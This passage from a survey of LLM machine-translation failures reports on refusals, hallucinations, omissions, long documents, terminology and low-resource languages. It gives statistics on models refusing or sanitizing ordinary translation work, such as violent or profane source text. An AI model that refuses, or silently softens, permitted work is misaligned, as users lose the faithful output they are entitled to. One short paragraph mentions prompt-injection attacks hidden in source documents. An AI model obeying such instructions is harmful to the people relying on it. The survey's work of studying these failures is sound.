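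Some older services returned nothing. In *MultiSlav* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave an empty response to 0.55% of requests and Google's PaLM 2 to 0.12%, all for sentences that touched on topics such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. The target language also mattered. An English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish, but the request for Czech triggered the content filter.

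Telling a model how to handle offensive text can make it refuse more often. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on social media posts and similar material. With guidelines that included an instruction to preserve profanity, the refusal rate rose to as much as 8% on two of the test sets. The instruction may have made the requests look more suspicious.

Models trained specifically for translation seem less likely to refuse. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a language model fine-tuned for translation refused toxic text less often than Llama 3 in every language tested. The program that counted refusals had some false positives in Malayalam and Levantine Arabic, so the size of the gap is less certain in those languages. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of translation into Irish, dropped the general assistants Copilot and Gemini after a pilot because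 they were long-winded and often refused.

A reader can see when a model refuses to translate. But if the model softens the text, for instance by replacing a description of a sexual assault with a vague phrase, a reader who doesn't know the source language has no sign that anything is missing. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) treats this "sanitizing" separately from refusals, added warnings and moral commentary. Its automatic judges agreed almost perfectly on which translation requests a model had refused (0.98, where 1 is complete agreement) and fairly well on warnings (0.80). The study concentrated on refusals and warnings and set the other two aside, so it doesn't measure sanitizing, which is the hardest of the four for a reader to notice.

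In WMT's test-suite task, researchers supply their own texts for the competing systems to translate. The 2026 programme published by Machine Translate includes Vasileva's challenge set for refusals, overgeneration and hallucination. That year, WMT also let test-suite authors specify the prompt for the first time, which matters because a few words in the prompt can greatly change the results.

### When the source is itself a request

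Assistant models are trained on many examples of questions being answered, so they may reply to a source text instead of translating it. A user translating a questionnaire may then get a set of answers without the questions.

*LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) tests whether models translate source texts that are themselves tasks, such as multiple-choice questions or requests for computer code. The evaluation checks whether the output is in the right language, keeps every answer option and adds nothing new. An ordinary quality score could miss a model that answers a question instead of translating it, because a correct answer in fluent Chinese is on topic and well written.

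The same weakness lets a hostile author hide instructions in a document that someone else will translate. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) presents a set of such attacks for testing translation systems.

### How detectors work

Researchers have tried several ways to detect text in a translation that has no basis in the source. Some require access to the model's internal activity or word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

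| Method | What it checks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Source contribution | How much each output word draws on the source | The translating model's internal activity |
| Model probability | How likely the model finds its own words | Word probabilities |
| Sentence similarity | Whether the two texts have a similar overall meaning | Only the two texts |
| Word alignment | Whether each output word has a partner in the source | Only the two texts |
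| LLM checker | Whether a language model finds unsupported content | Only the two texts |

Source contribution comes closest to measuring the suspected cause. Methods such as ALTI+, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate how much each source word and each earlier output word contributed to the choice of the next word, as shares that add up to 1. If the source's share was 0.7 for "comprimidos" but only 0.2 for "comidas" ("meals"), "comidas" looks suspicious. Low values are normal for some words, such as the "de" in "más de", so the method flags whole sentences to which the source contributed unusually little.

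Using a model's own probability is simpler. The usual score for a translation of $T$ words is the average log-probability,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

A correct translation can score worse on average log-probability per word than one with invented advice. If each of the eight words in "No tome más de dos comprimidos al día" ("Take no more than two tablets a day") has a probability of 0.9, the score is −0.11. If the model adds "con las comidas" ("with meals"), where "con" has a probability of 0.05 and the other two words have 0.9, the score falls to −0.37, which might trigger a warning. If the model adds nothing but replaces "comprimidos" with "pastillas", a correct alternative with a probability of 0.05, the score is −0.47.

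Even so, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found average log-probability the best of the detectors they compared on conventional output. More recently, Wang and colleagues found further support for it by grouping translations according to how much of the source's meaning survived. Between 30% and 80%, quality-estimation scores no longer tracked faithfulness, but average log-probability kept rising with it. They interpret this as a sign that a model assigns lower probability to its output when it writes something false. But the translations came from Meta's NLLB and the probabilities from GemmaX2, so the test did not measure a model's confidence in its own output. The result still suggests that an open model could check the output of a closed service. It is better evidence about missing content than about invented content, because the measure of faithfulness counted only the meaning that survived.

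To compare sentences across languages, a program such as LaBSE turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and computes

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. A sentence about museum photos would score low against one about tablets. Adding "with meals" would barely change the score, and Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE inadequate for small additions on the same topic.

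They therefore built a detector based on word alignment. A program matches the words of the translation to those of the source, and the detector flags any run of two or more output words without a match. In the tablets example, "al día" matches "a day", but "con las comidas" matches nothing, so the detector would flag it. They compared the detector with a quality-estimation model that they had further trained on artificial examples of overgeneration. In the table, precision is the share of flagged translations that contained an overgeneration, and recall is the share of overgenerations that the method found.

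| Test set | Overgenerations | Quality estimation: precision / recall | Alignment: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 WMT competition | 54 of 4,901 | 86% / 80% | 89% / 100% |
| Automatic post-editing | 22 of 44 | 100% / 36% | 95% / 95% |
| Problems seen in development | 239 of 955 | 98% / 54% | 20% / 34% |
| English to Italian, small additions | 22 of 197 | 100% / 18% | 22% / 77% |

The WMT results look better than they should because Vasileva and Sim took the overgenerations from translations that people had scored 10 or lower out of 100 and the good examples from those scored 100, leaving out the difficult middle. The Italian row is a better guide to subtle additions. The alignment method found 17 of the 22 Italian additions but also raised 59 false alarms. Only three of these were clear cases of explicitation. Many others came from ordinary differences between the languages,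 such as a single English "get" that took three words in Italian. The five additions the method missed were single words, including "breathtaking", which the model had added to a description of a sea view.

LLM checkers are given the source and the translation and asked whether the translation contains unsupported content. In 2024, Benkirane and colleagues found that these checkers beat a specialized detector in well-resourced languages and roughly matched it in low-resource ones. Wu and colleagues report that their three LLM judges agreed with the linguists on 94% of invented additions and nearly all other failures. But that test was close to circular, because the same judges had picked out the cases. It also included no good translations, so it couldn't measure how often the judges raise false alarms.

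Detectors can combine several of these signals. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) uses the translating model's confidence and a cross-lingual encoder that labels each English word in a translation from Sinhala as supported or hallucinated. Its artificial errors include changed numbers, swapped names and sentences in which the wrong person performs the action. Such errors are easy to produce in bulk, but a detector that does well on them may still miss the mistakes real translation systems make.

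### Do newer models and other settings help?

Newer models have fewer of the failures that researchers first studied. Wu and colleagues found hallucination rates at or near zero when they tested leading language models on benchmarks built from older systems' mistakes. Unwanted comments have also declined in at least one model family. When the prompt gave only the language names, Qian and Scherrer's program flagged comments in 56% of the output from Qwen2.5 32B but 4% from the newer Qwen3 30B. Other recent models still added comments to most of their translations unless the prompt included an instruction not to.

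The effect of thinking mode is less clear. With the most basic prompt, the thinking version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was flagged slightly less often than the non-thinking version (3.5% compared with 4.7%), but the difference nearly disappeared with the strictest prompt. Wu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models mix languages more, because DeepSeek-R1 had an especially severe problem with Vietnamese that its base model did not have. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since it comes from only two models and a set of unusually difficult texts.

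Removing randomness from word choice doesn't eliminate these failures. Wu and colleagues ran the commercial models in their study at a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick the most probable word at each step, and all 5,435 confirmed failures occurred at that setting.

A more direct approach is to change what the system searches for. In 2024 Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi proposed choosing a translation that is probable given the real source $x$ but improbable given an unrelated source $x'$:

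$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log P(y \mid x').$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" would score poorly if the system tended to write it for any source. A second version penalized text that was also probable when the request named the wrong language. Together, the methods greatly reduced loops and wrong-language output in two conventional multilingual systems, but the only evidence for language models was a small trial with Llama 2.

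A service can also send a suspect text to another system. Guerreiro and colleagues found that hallucinations tended to persist when the backup was trained on the same data as the original, and that a less similar system corrected more of them. A larger model from the same family may therefore be a poor backup, even if its average quality is higher.

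## What do translations leave out or get wrong?

Language models now translate short texts fairly completely, but they still leave material out of long ones. A missing sentence is harder for a reader to notice than invented text, because the text on either side usually still reads smoothly. The models also make errors of meaning, such as a wrong term or a reversed role, in otherwise fluent translations.

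### Why short outputs score well

The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers it. Suppose the medicine label has a second sentence and reads, "Do not take more than two tablets a day. Stop taking them and call your doctor if you develop a rash, swelling of the face or difficulty breathing."

As before, the eight Spanish words of the first sentence have a probability of 0.9 each. The second sentence takes about 19 words in Spanish. There are many good ways to write it (a rash can be "sarpullido" or "erupción"), and they have to share the probability, so suppose each word gets 0.8. After the first sentence, the model could also stop, and it gives this a probability of only 0.02. Leaving aside the stop at the very end, which is nearly certain, the two candidates compare as follows:

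$$\text{both sentences: } 0.9^8 \times 0.8^{19} \approx 0.0062, \qquad \text{first sentence only: } 0.9^8 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0086.$$

The translation without the warning is more probable overall, even though the next word of the full version was 40 times as likely as stopping there. A program that picks the most likely word at each step would therefore include the warning, while one that found the most probable translation overall would leave it out.

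Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that always finds a network's most probable translation. The search was practical because a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows, so the program could drop any that fell below the best complete one found so far. They ran it with a conventional English-to-German network on 2,169 news sentences. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a much stronger system, it was still empty for 25.8%. When the output had to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many translations were still less than half the source's length.

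Users rarely saw empty translations because ordinary systems keep only a few partial translations at a time and so usually missed the empty one. Many developers also divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the example above, this gives −0.53 for the short version and −0.18 for the full one, so the full one scores higher. Stahlberg and Byrne found that this correction produced translations of about the right length, but exhaustive search with the correction still scored slightly worse than ordinary limited search without it.

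Language models usually write one word at a time without searching for the best whole text, so this bias probably explains little of what they leave out. But if a model draws its words at random, even a tiny chance of stopping too soon adds up over a long document. With a 1-in-1,000 chance after each sentence, the model would cut short about 39% of 500-sentence documents.

Training can also leave omissions uncorrected. Wang and colleagues, who showed that quality-estimation rewards can favor incomplete translations, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to estimate how much of the source's meaning each translation kept. On texts from the 2023 WMT competition, the averages ranged from 95.1% for ALMA-13B-R, an open translation model, to 97.9% for GPT-4o. Preference training with an ordinary quality-estimation reward raised the open model GemmaX2's average from 96.1% to 97.1%, while the team's full method,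 which also penalized missing and invented content, raised it to 97.9%.

### Long documents

When translating a long document, a model may skip a paragraph, merge several into one or stop partway through. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models from the 2024 generation on a Chinese novel. They cut the novel into pieces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and had each model translate the pieces into English one at a time. A program then matched sentences in the original and the translation by meaning and counted those without a match.

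For most models, quality fell sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, largely because they left out more sentences or added more that had no source. Given 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM wrote a summary in English instead of a translation. The exception was Qwen2.5 72B, which stayed fairly stable and even improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens. The program probably undercounted omissions. When the team deleted 10% of the sentences from other translations as a test, the program reported only 5.8% as unmatched.

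One likely cause is that the models had learned translation using shorter texts. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) cites work by Bai and colleagues showing that the length of text a model can reliably write depends on the length of the texts in its fine-tuning data. It also cites evidence that models translate later sentences in a document worse than earlier ones.

A common remedy is to cut the document into pieces. *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept the pieces between 256 and 512 tokens, both in training and in use. Cutting a 1,100-token document every 512 tokens would leave a final piece of only 76 tokens, so the program looks for sentence breaks that keep every piece within the range. Before any new training, translating in pieces raised Qwen2.5 7B's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.0 for translation out of English. It made no real difference for translation into English (35.5 for whole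 documents and 35.4 for pieces).

Splitting a document, however, can separate a pronoun or a name from the passage that explains it. *DelTA* (2024) describes a system that translates one sentence at a time, because models sometimes skipped sentences when they translated several together. To make up for the lost context, it stores key information from earlier in the document and adds it to the prompt for each new sentence.

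*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes the checks in a working translation website. The companies that run the models usually report why an output ended, so the site can reject anything that stopped at the length limit. But this doesn't catch an output that ends normally after dropping most of the paragraphs. For sources with at least four paragraphs and 400 characters, the site also rejects a translation with both less than 70% of the source's paragraph count and less than 15% of its character count. Because both conditions must hold, a translation that lost half its paragraphs would usually pass.

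The software around a model can also lose text. In an earlier version of Yu's site, if the connection broke, the program could match the last saved sentence to the wrong place in the source and resume from there. The translation then skipped a sentence but still looked continuous.

### Two audits of current models

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* compares two generations of the company's translation model on 5,000 texts from real use, 500 from each of ten subject areas. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, marked the errors without comparing the output to a human translation. The table, from *Hy-MT3*, gives the share of translations with at least one error of each type.

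| Error type | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| Wrong or inconsistent term | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 16.5% | 9.8% |

One omission was in a headline about a hockey team's "chippy exhibition victory", meaning a win in a rough match that didn't count toward the season. The older model translated this into Chinese as a narrow victory and left out that the match was an exhibition.

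The audit counted omissions and additions together, so it doesn't show how often text was missing. The rates are also uncertain, because this pair of judges often disagreed with human experts about which of two translations was better. The company wanted the scoring method partly to guide development, so the newer model may have become better at scoring well with the judges as well as at translating, though that probably can't explain all of such a large drop in omissions and additions. Many of the remaining mistranslations must have been small, since the newer model's average score was 91.3 out of 100.

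A second audit used texts for which several good translations already existed. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture into English from Pali, an ancient Indian language. They turned each machine translation and three published human translations into lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then measured how far the machine version was from the human ones:

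$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert c - \bar{r} \rVert}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert r_i - \bar{r} \rVert}.$$

Here $c$ is the machine translation, $r_1$ to $r_3$ are the human ones and $\bar{r}$ is their average. A drift of 2 means the machine version is twice as far from the average as a typical human version. Of the 6,800 translations, only the 1,203 with a drift above 1.5 went to a panel of three language models. The panel judged 865 of them to be acceptable variations, while 169 had minor errors and 169 had major errors, which would mislead a reader about the meaning.

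| Type of major error | All four models | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission or truncation | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Religious term | 35 | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong person or role | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Addition or hallucination | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Negation | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Abbreviated passage not filled in | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Other, including numbers | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 169 | 116 | 53 |

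Omission was the most common major error overall, but 48 of the 52 cases came from Grok. In the other three models, wrong terms and wrong roles were much more common than omissions. The models had thinking turned off or kept to a minimum and translated passages in batches, so Grok may omit less under other conditions.

The major errors found ranged from 0.5% of all 1,700 passages for GPT-5.5 to 6.8% for Grok. These figures are minimums because the panel saw only the translations that differed most from the human ones. One of the researchers also checked 200 translations with a drift below 1.5 and found three major errors. At that rate, the roughly 5,600 translations the panel didn't see would contain about 80 more, although the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

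Selecting by drift also catches the loss of half a passage more easily than the loss of a "not", which may barely change the list of numbers. The table therefore probably understates how common reversed negations are relative to omissions.

The panel's judgments of severity were also rough. In a separate check of 300 translations, the panel recognized 10 of the 15 errors that the researcher considered major, and called five minor errors major. But it never classed a major error as an acceptable variation.

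### Specialized terms

A translated term can be wrong even if every word is translated sensibly. "Governing Council" has several possible Spanish translations, but the European Central Bank calls its own "Consejo de Gobierno". A model must have learned the official name in training or find it in a glossary.

For its 2025 terminology task, WMT (2025) asked teams to translate texts about finance and information technology three times, once with no glossary, once with the correct translations of technical terms, and once with translations of random words from the text, such as "February" and "more strongly". The random list served as a control because any list of correct translations gives away part of the answer. If real terms help more than random words, the difference comes from the terminology itself. The organizers later reported that real glossaries improved both the terms and the overall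 quality, while random lists helped less.

WMT also measured how consistently systems translate a term within a document. If a term occurs ten times and a system translates it the same way seven times, the other three count as deviations. Inconsistency matters in a contract, where a new word may suggest a new meaning. However, a system can also use the same term throughout a document even if it is wrong.

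Reported error rates for terminology vary widely. The language-model judges reported a term error in 17.9% of the newer Tencent model's translations of the real-world texts. In a test on video games, human evaluators found term errors in only 0.08% of the model's samples, compared with 0.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tencent had built that test with the makers of Honor of Kings and collected game texts to improve the model. The two tests probably also counted different things as errors, so neither figure is a general rate of terminology errors.

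Rare terms can ruin the translation of one passage while the text around it is translated well. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three models on 20 passages from two works by Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. Most translations of one work scored above 90 out of 100. In the other work, translations of two of the ten passages failed badly, scoring from 0 to about 66. Without those two passages, the average scores for the two works were less than 4 points apart. Metzger and colleagues cite research on ancient Greek as evidence that rare technical terms can predict such failures.

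### Negation, numbers and who did what

Negation often depends on a very small part of the text. In Turkish, a single syllable separates "geldi" ("came") from "gelmedi" ("did not come"). In the Pali audit, negation accounted for 18 of the 169 major errors.

Numbers and lists accounted for only five. Digits are easy to copy, but languages group and abbreviate large numbers differently. In a central-bank text from the WMT terminology task's sample data, the English has "€15 billion" and the Spanish has "15mm de euros", where "mm" stands for thousands of millions. In English-language finance, "mm" usually means millions, so a system that copied the abbreviation into English would make the amount a thousand times too small.

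A system can convert a number correctly and still get the rest of the sentence wrong. *Hy-MT3* includes a Chinese sports headline that says a person named Xia Yuyu had moved 1.4 billion people. Chinese writes this number as 14 units of a hundred million, and both Tencent models converted it correctly, but the older model translated the person's name as "the summer rains".

Errors about who did what can be harder to notice, because all the right people are still in the sentence. In one Pali passage, the daughters of Māra, a demon who tempts the Buddha, offer to capture the Buddha and bring him under their father's control. In one machine translation, they tell their father, "we will bind you with the snare of lust", which makes him the captive instead of the Buddha. All three judges said this was wrong, and none of the three human translations makes the same error.

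Many languages let a writer leave out the subject, which English normally requires. The Spanish sentence "Lo amenazó con un cuchillo" can mean "He threatened him with a knife" or "She threatened him with a knife." Only the context shows which is meant, so a model given one sentence at a time can get the pronoun wrong.

### Gender

Translating from English into Spanish often requires guessing a gender that the English doesn't specify. "I was tired" is "estaba cansado" if the speaker is a man and "estaba cansada" if she is a woman. Masculine forms are more common in much of the training data, partly because Spanish also uses them for mixed groups. If 70% of similar sentences in the data are masculine, a system that always picks the more probable form will use the masculine every time.

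Stereotypes can override this default, and even clear evidence in the source. In 2019 Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer tested six translation systems and found all of them more accurate when a person's gender matched the stereotype for their job. The problem persists in current models. In the nurses example from Zouhar and colleagues, all three systems made the men's record holders female in Czech. Google's version could also be read as being about two sisters, because the Czech word "sestra" means both "nurse" and "sister". The human translator avoided the problem by using "zdravotníci", a masculine word for health workers.

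Zouhar and colleagues point out that a language model used as a judge may make the same assumption about nurses and miss the error unless it has a rule to check the gender.

Correcting these errors takes more work when the person referred to is a woman. In *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi and colleagues had 90 people edit machine translations so that they referred correctly to either a woman or a man. The feminine versions needed significantly more changes and time, which made them more expensive to produce. The usual automatic measures of gender bias did not reflect the size of this difference.

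## Which languages have gained least?

Translation has improved least for languages that have little written text online and no well-resourced relative. Examples include Dinka in South Sudan, Kanuri around Lake Chad, and Maasai in Kenya and Tanzania. Translating into these languages is usually harder than translating out of them.

In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a family of Meta models built to cover 1,600 languages. They grouped about 275 test languages by how much translated text was available for training. The table compares an ordinary Llama 3 model with Meta's translation model of the same size, which is also based on Llama 3. The scores are chrF++, a version of chrF that counts matching words as well as characters.

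| Translated text available | Into English: Llama 3 | Into English: Meta's model | From English: Llama 3 | From English: Meta's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 61.0 | 65.1 | 52.7 | 60.7 |
| Medium | 39.8 | 53.5 | 26.0 | 45.8 |
| Low | 27.5 | 38.7 | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| Very low | 21.6 | 27.6 | 9.5 | 18.8 |
| Zero | 20.6 | 21.6 | 8.2 | 12.6 |

The extra training raised scores for translation from English by about 20 points for medium-resource languages, but by only 4 for languages with no translated text. When a model translates into English, it already writes English well, and a few familiar words may be enough for it to work out the general meaning of the source. When it translates into a language it has rarely seen, it has to get every ending and spelling right.

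### Help and interference from related languages

A related language with plenty of data can make up for some of the shortage. *LLiMba* (2026) describes adapting a small model to Sardinian, a Romance language with about a million speakers that no major translation service supports. The model already handled other Romance languages, so it mainly had to learn Sardinian vocabulary, spelling and idioms. Tibetan lacks this advantage because it is unlike every other language in that model's training data.

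The 2025 WMT competition included Bhojpuri and Maasai, which are at opposite ends of this range. Kocmi and colleagues report that the best Bhojpuri system averaged 94.5 out of 100 in human evaluation, and the best Maasai system 11.5. Bhojpuri is close to Hindi and uses the same script. Maasai, like Dinka, is a Nilotic language, and no Nilotic language has much text online. Bhojpuri also has many more speakers than Maasai, so its similarity to Hindi probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

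Models can also write in a related language instead of the one requested. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) tested five models on Sylheti, which has about 11 million speakers and which the researchers treat as a dialect of Bangla. When asked for Sylheti, the models often wrote something close to standard Bangla. For example, they replaced "furi", the Sylheti word for "girl", with a form of the Bangla "meye".

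A simplified calculation shows how this can happen even when the model has registered the request. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to the text being Sylheti and 20% to its being Bangla. Sylheti has no settled spelling, so suppose four spellings of its word for "girl" each have a probability of 0.2 in Sylheti text. The Bangla word has a probability of 0.9 in Bangla text and 0.05 in Sylheti text. The probabilities for the next word are then

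$$\text{each Sylheti spelling: } 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16, \qquad \text{Bangla word: } 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.22.$$

The model picks the Bangla word. The chance that the text is Sylheti then falls from 80% to about 18% (0.04 / 0.22), which makes the next word even more likely to be Bangla. Real networks don't keep such explicit odds, but they favor the neighboring language with more text and more consistent spelling in the same way.

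Prama and colleagues tried to counter it by including in the prompt grammar rules, a dictionary of Sylheti words and a request to check for authentic usage. Human annotators then checked 200 sentences in each direction for hallucinations.

| Prompt | Translations with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Plain request, five examples, or step-by-step reasoning | Typically 15–17% |
| Rules, dictionary and authenticity check | 12.6–13.8%, depending on the model |

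The difference is small for samples of this size, though the new prompt had the lowest rate with all five models. Even with that prompt, about one translation in eight failed. The annotators also counted content inconsistent with the source, so some of these cases may be what other studies call mistranslations.

### A test for the next pandemic

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) is the most practical test of small languages. It tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) on about 2,100 sentences that translators had put into many languages during the COVID-19 pandemic. The sentences came from Wikipedia, medical papers, news, public announcements and 104 lines of medical conversation. Most of the language models are small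 and cheap, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the strongest current models might do better.

Bansal and colleagues called a system usable for a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it met only one of these thresholds. The table shows the best result from any system.

| Languages | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| 9 widely used languages, such as French and Swahili | All usable | All usable |
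| 8 other large Asian languages, such as Bengali and Tamil | All usable | Malay, Burmese and Tagalog usable, the rest borderline |
| 19 priority languages for aid work, such as Somali and Dinka | About half usable | Khmer and Lingala usable, the rest borderline or worse |

Both successes in the bottom right corner are doubtful. Khmer is written without spaces between words, so the team scored it by characters, which tends to inflate the result. Lingala passed only because of Microsoft's system, which had a BLEU score of 44.2, while the next best system scored 15.9. Microsoft's system may have led by so much because it had trained on the Lingala test sentences, which have been public since 2020.

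Five of the priority languages had no usable system in either direction: Dinka, Kanuri, Nigerian Fulfulde, Kinyarwanda and Eritrean Tigrinya. Dinka was the only one without even a borderline system into English.

The researchers found that much of the English that language models produced from Dinka and Kanuri was invented. In many cases, the entire set of medical conversations was invented. Gemini translated a line that mentioned a patient's history of diabetes as "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a remark about people having ten fingers and ten toes. A model could also invent a whole story from a single recognizable word. For example, Panama's rule on face masks became an account of the Panama Papers and tax evasion.

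An aid worker would probably notice that these are nonsense. Other errors were more believable. Gemini translated a Fulfulde sentence about ways of measuring mortality as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." It also translated a Dinka sentence to say that the World Health Organization had not yet approved masks against COVID-19, when the original said that the organization did not recommend coveralls.

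Four evaluators compared a sample of the English output with the correct English. Depending on the evaluator, between 38% and 60% of Gemini's Dinka translations had a critical error. Even Microsoft's Lingala translations, which passed both thresholds and so count as "usable", had a critical error in 7% of sentences, or about one in 14. The evaluators' ratings also suggested that a BLEU score of about 23.5 would be enough for output into English, so some languages classed as borderline may be usable, though that estimate rests on seven data points.

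Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences, often explaining that it lacked reliable knowledge of the language. For an aid worker, a refusal is better than an invented translation. The study classed refusals, blanks, repetition and output in the wrong language as failures, but not irrelevant English, so it counted GPT-5.4-mini as supporting all 36 languages. OpenAI's content filters also blocked 34% of GPT-5.4-mini's translations from Dinka and 27% of those from Lingala. The full GPT-5.4 always wrote Sorani instead of Kurmanji, a Kurdish variety with a different script, although GPT-5.4-mini got this right.

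Google had the highest scores for most languages in both directions. The language models also did well in the widely used languages, but in the priority languages they usually scored lower than the dedicated services. But a service can get worse without notice. Google's chrF++ score for translating Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026.

The gaps matter most in Africa, where epidemics made up 32% of natural disasters between 1995 and 2022, compared with less than 6% on every other continent, according to figures cited by Bansal and colleagues. Arabic, Swahili and Lingala were the only African languages that passed in both directions.

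### Where there has been progress

*Hy-MT3* reports large gains for 64 languages that Tencent's previous translation model didn't officially support. The average score rose from 63.9 to 91.5 for translation to and from Chinese, and from 67.8 to 92.7 for translation to and from English. A second scoring method showed smaller gains, of about 20 points in each case. However, the 64 languages include Greek, Swedish and Hungarian, which have plenty of text available, and Alibaba's general model Qwen3.8-Max already scored about as well on the same set. Tencent's list includes Somali and Amharic but not Dinka or Kanuri.

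Alastruey and colleagues estimate that the main model in Meta's project gives passable English from 440 languages, meaning that it usually conveys the core of a sentence, compared with 221 for NLLB, Meta's 2022 model. But both give good translations from only about 130. In translation from English, other models' scores fell to near chance after 300 to 400 languages, while Meta's stayed above chance for about 1,200, though this is a much lower standard than being readable.

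Human evaluators confirmed the improvement on a smaller scale. Across 57 language pairs, they gave Meta's model an average of 3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for the strongest competing system. The largest gain was in translation from better-resourced into poorly resourced languages, where the average rose from 1.61 to 2.99. For Hausa into Kanuri, most translations from both systems still got the lowest possible score.

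For its 2026 competition, WMT added Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Europe, and Ladin and Ligurian, two Romance languages of Italy. These three are a harder test than most of Tencent's 64 languages, but *Hy-MT3* omits them from its WMT results. Some entries suggest that a language model alone isn't enough. The programme published by Machine Translate lists a paper about "the limits of LLM adaptation" for Ligurian and Ladin, and a Northern Sámi system that returns to the field's oldest method, using crossed dictionaries and translated rules.

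### What a score means when few people can check it

Learned metrics need human judgments to train on, and most small languages have none. Kocmi and colleagues therefore used only chrF++ for their automatic ranking of the Maasai and Bhojpuri systems. Even when a learned metric can score a language, its scores may barely change with translation quality. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) tested seven models on translation from Piedmontese, a language of northwestern Italy, into Italian. The models' BLEU scores ranged from 32 to 46, but their COMET scores ranged only from 0.91 to 0.94.

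Meta's figure of 440 languages is also an extrapolation. The team measured how MetricX scores relate to human ratings in languages where it had both, then applied that relationship to Bible translations in 1,560 languages. Much of the training text in small languages is religious, so a model that translates a Bible verse adequately may still fail on a conversation about chest pain. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that none of their metrics can properly measure the grammar or naturalness of output in the rarest languages.

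Developers of metrics have the same problem. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) needed Northern Sámi examples to develop their evaluation system, but neither speaks the language. They took 2,000 passages and damaged half of them by changing punctuation, deleting words, adding random ones or inserting English. They say that these examples are not as good as real data. A method tuned on them could learn to spot a stray English word but still miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

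Human scores also need careful interpretation. For Bhojpuri, the correlation between annotators was 0.85, which makes the high score more believable. For Maasai it was 0.17. That could mean the annotators were unreliable, but correlation is also low when nearly every translation is bad and the scores hardly vary. In the Sylheti study, BLEU scores were better for translation into Bangla, but the annotators' error penalties were lower for translation into Sylheti. BLEU may have penalised correct Sylheti that was spelled differently from the reference.

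Any English speaker can compare a translation into English with a correct version, so a low score in that direction is fairly trustworthy. A high score for translation into a small language is much less trustworthy unless speakers of that language have read the output. Bansal and colleagues' evaluators checked only English output, so nobody checked the translations out of English that would give health advice to the people who need it.

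### When machine translations become training data

Poor translations can also make later systems worse when developers collect machine-translated pages from the web as ordinary text and the next model learns their mistakes as normal usage. Small languages are the most exposed. If 500 machine-translated articles were added to the web, they would make up 0.05% of the pages in a language that previously had a million, but a third of the pages in a language that had 1,000.

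In 2024 Thompson and colleagues examined billions of sentences from the web in 90 languages. More than half of the translated sentences existed in at least three languages, and these tended to be simple and poorly translated. They concluded that machines had produced much of this text, and that it made up a large share of everything online in lower-resource languages. They inferred this from the number of languages each sentence appeared in and from automatic quality scores, so their evidence is indirect.

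Wikipedia is a particular worry because it is one of the largest sources of text in many small languages. In September 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The administrator of the Greenlandic edition found that people who didn't speak the language had written most of it. He asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Neither the magazine nor Thompson and colleagues measured how much such text has harmed later models.

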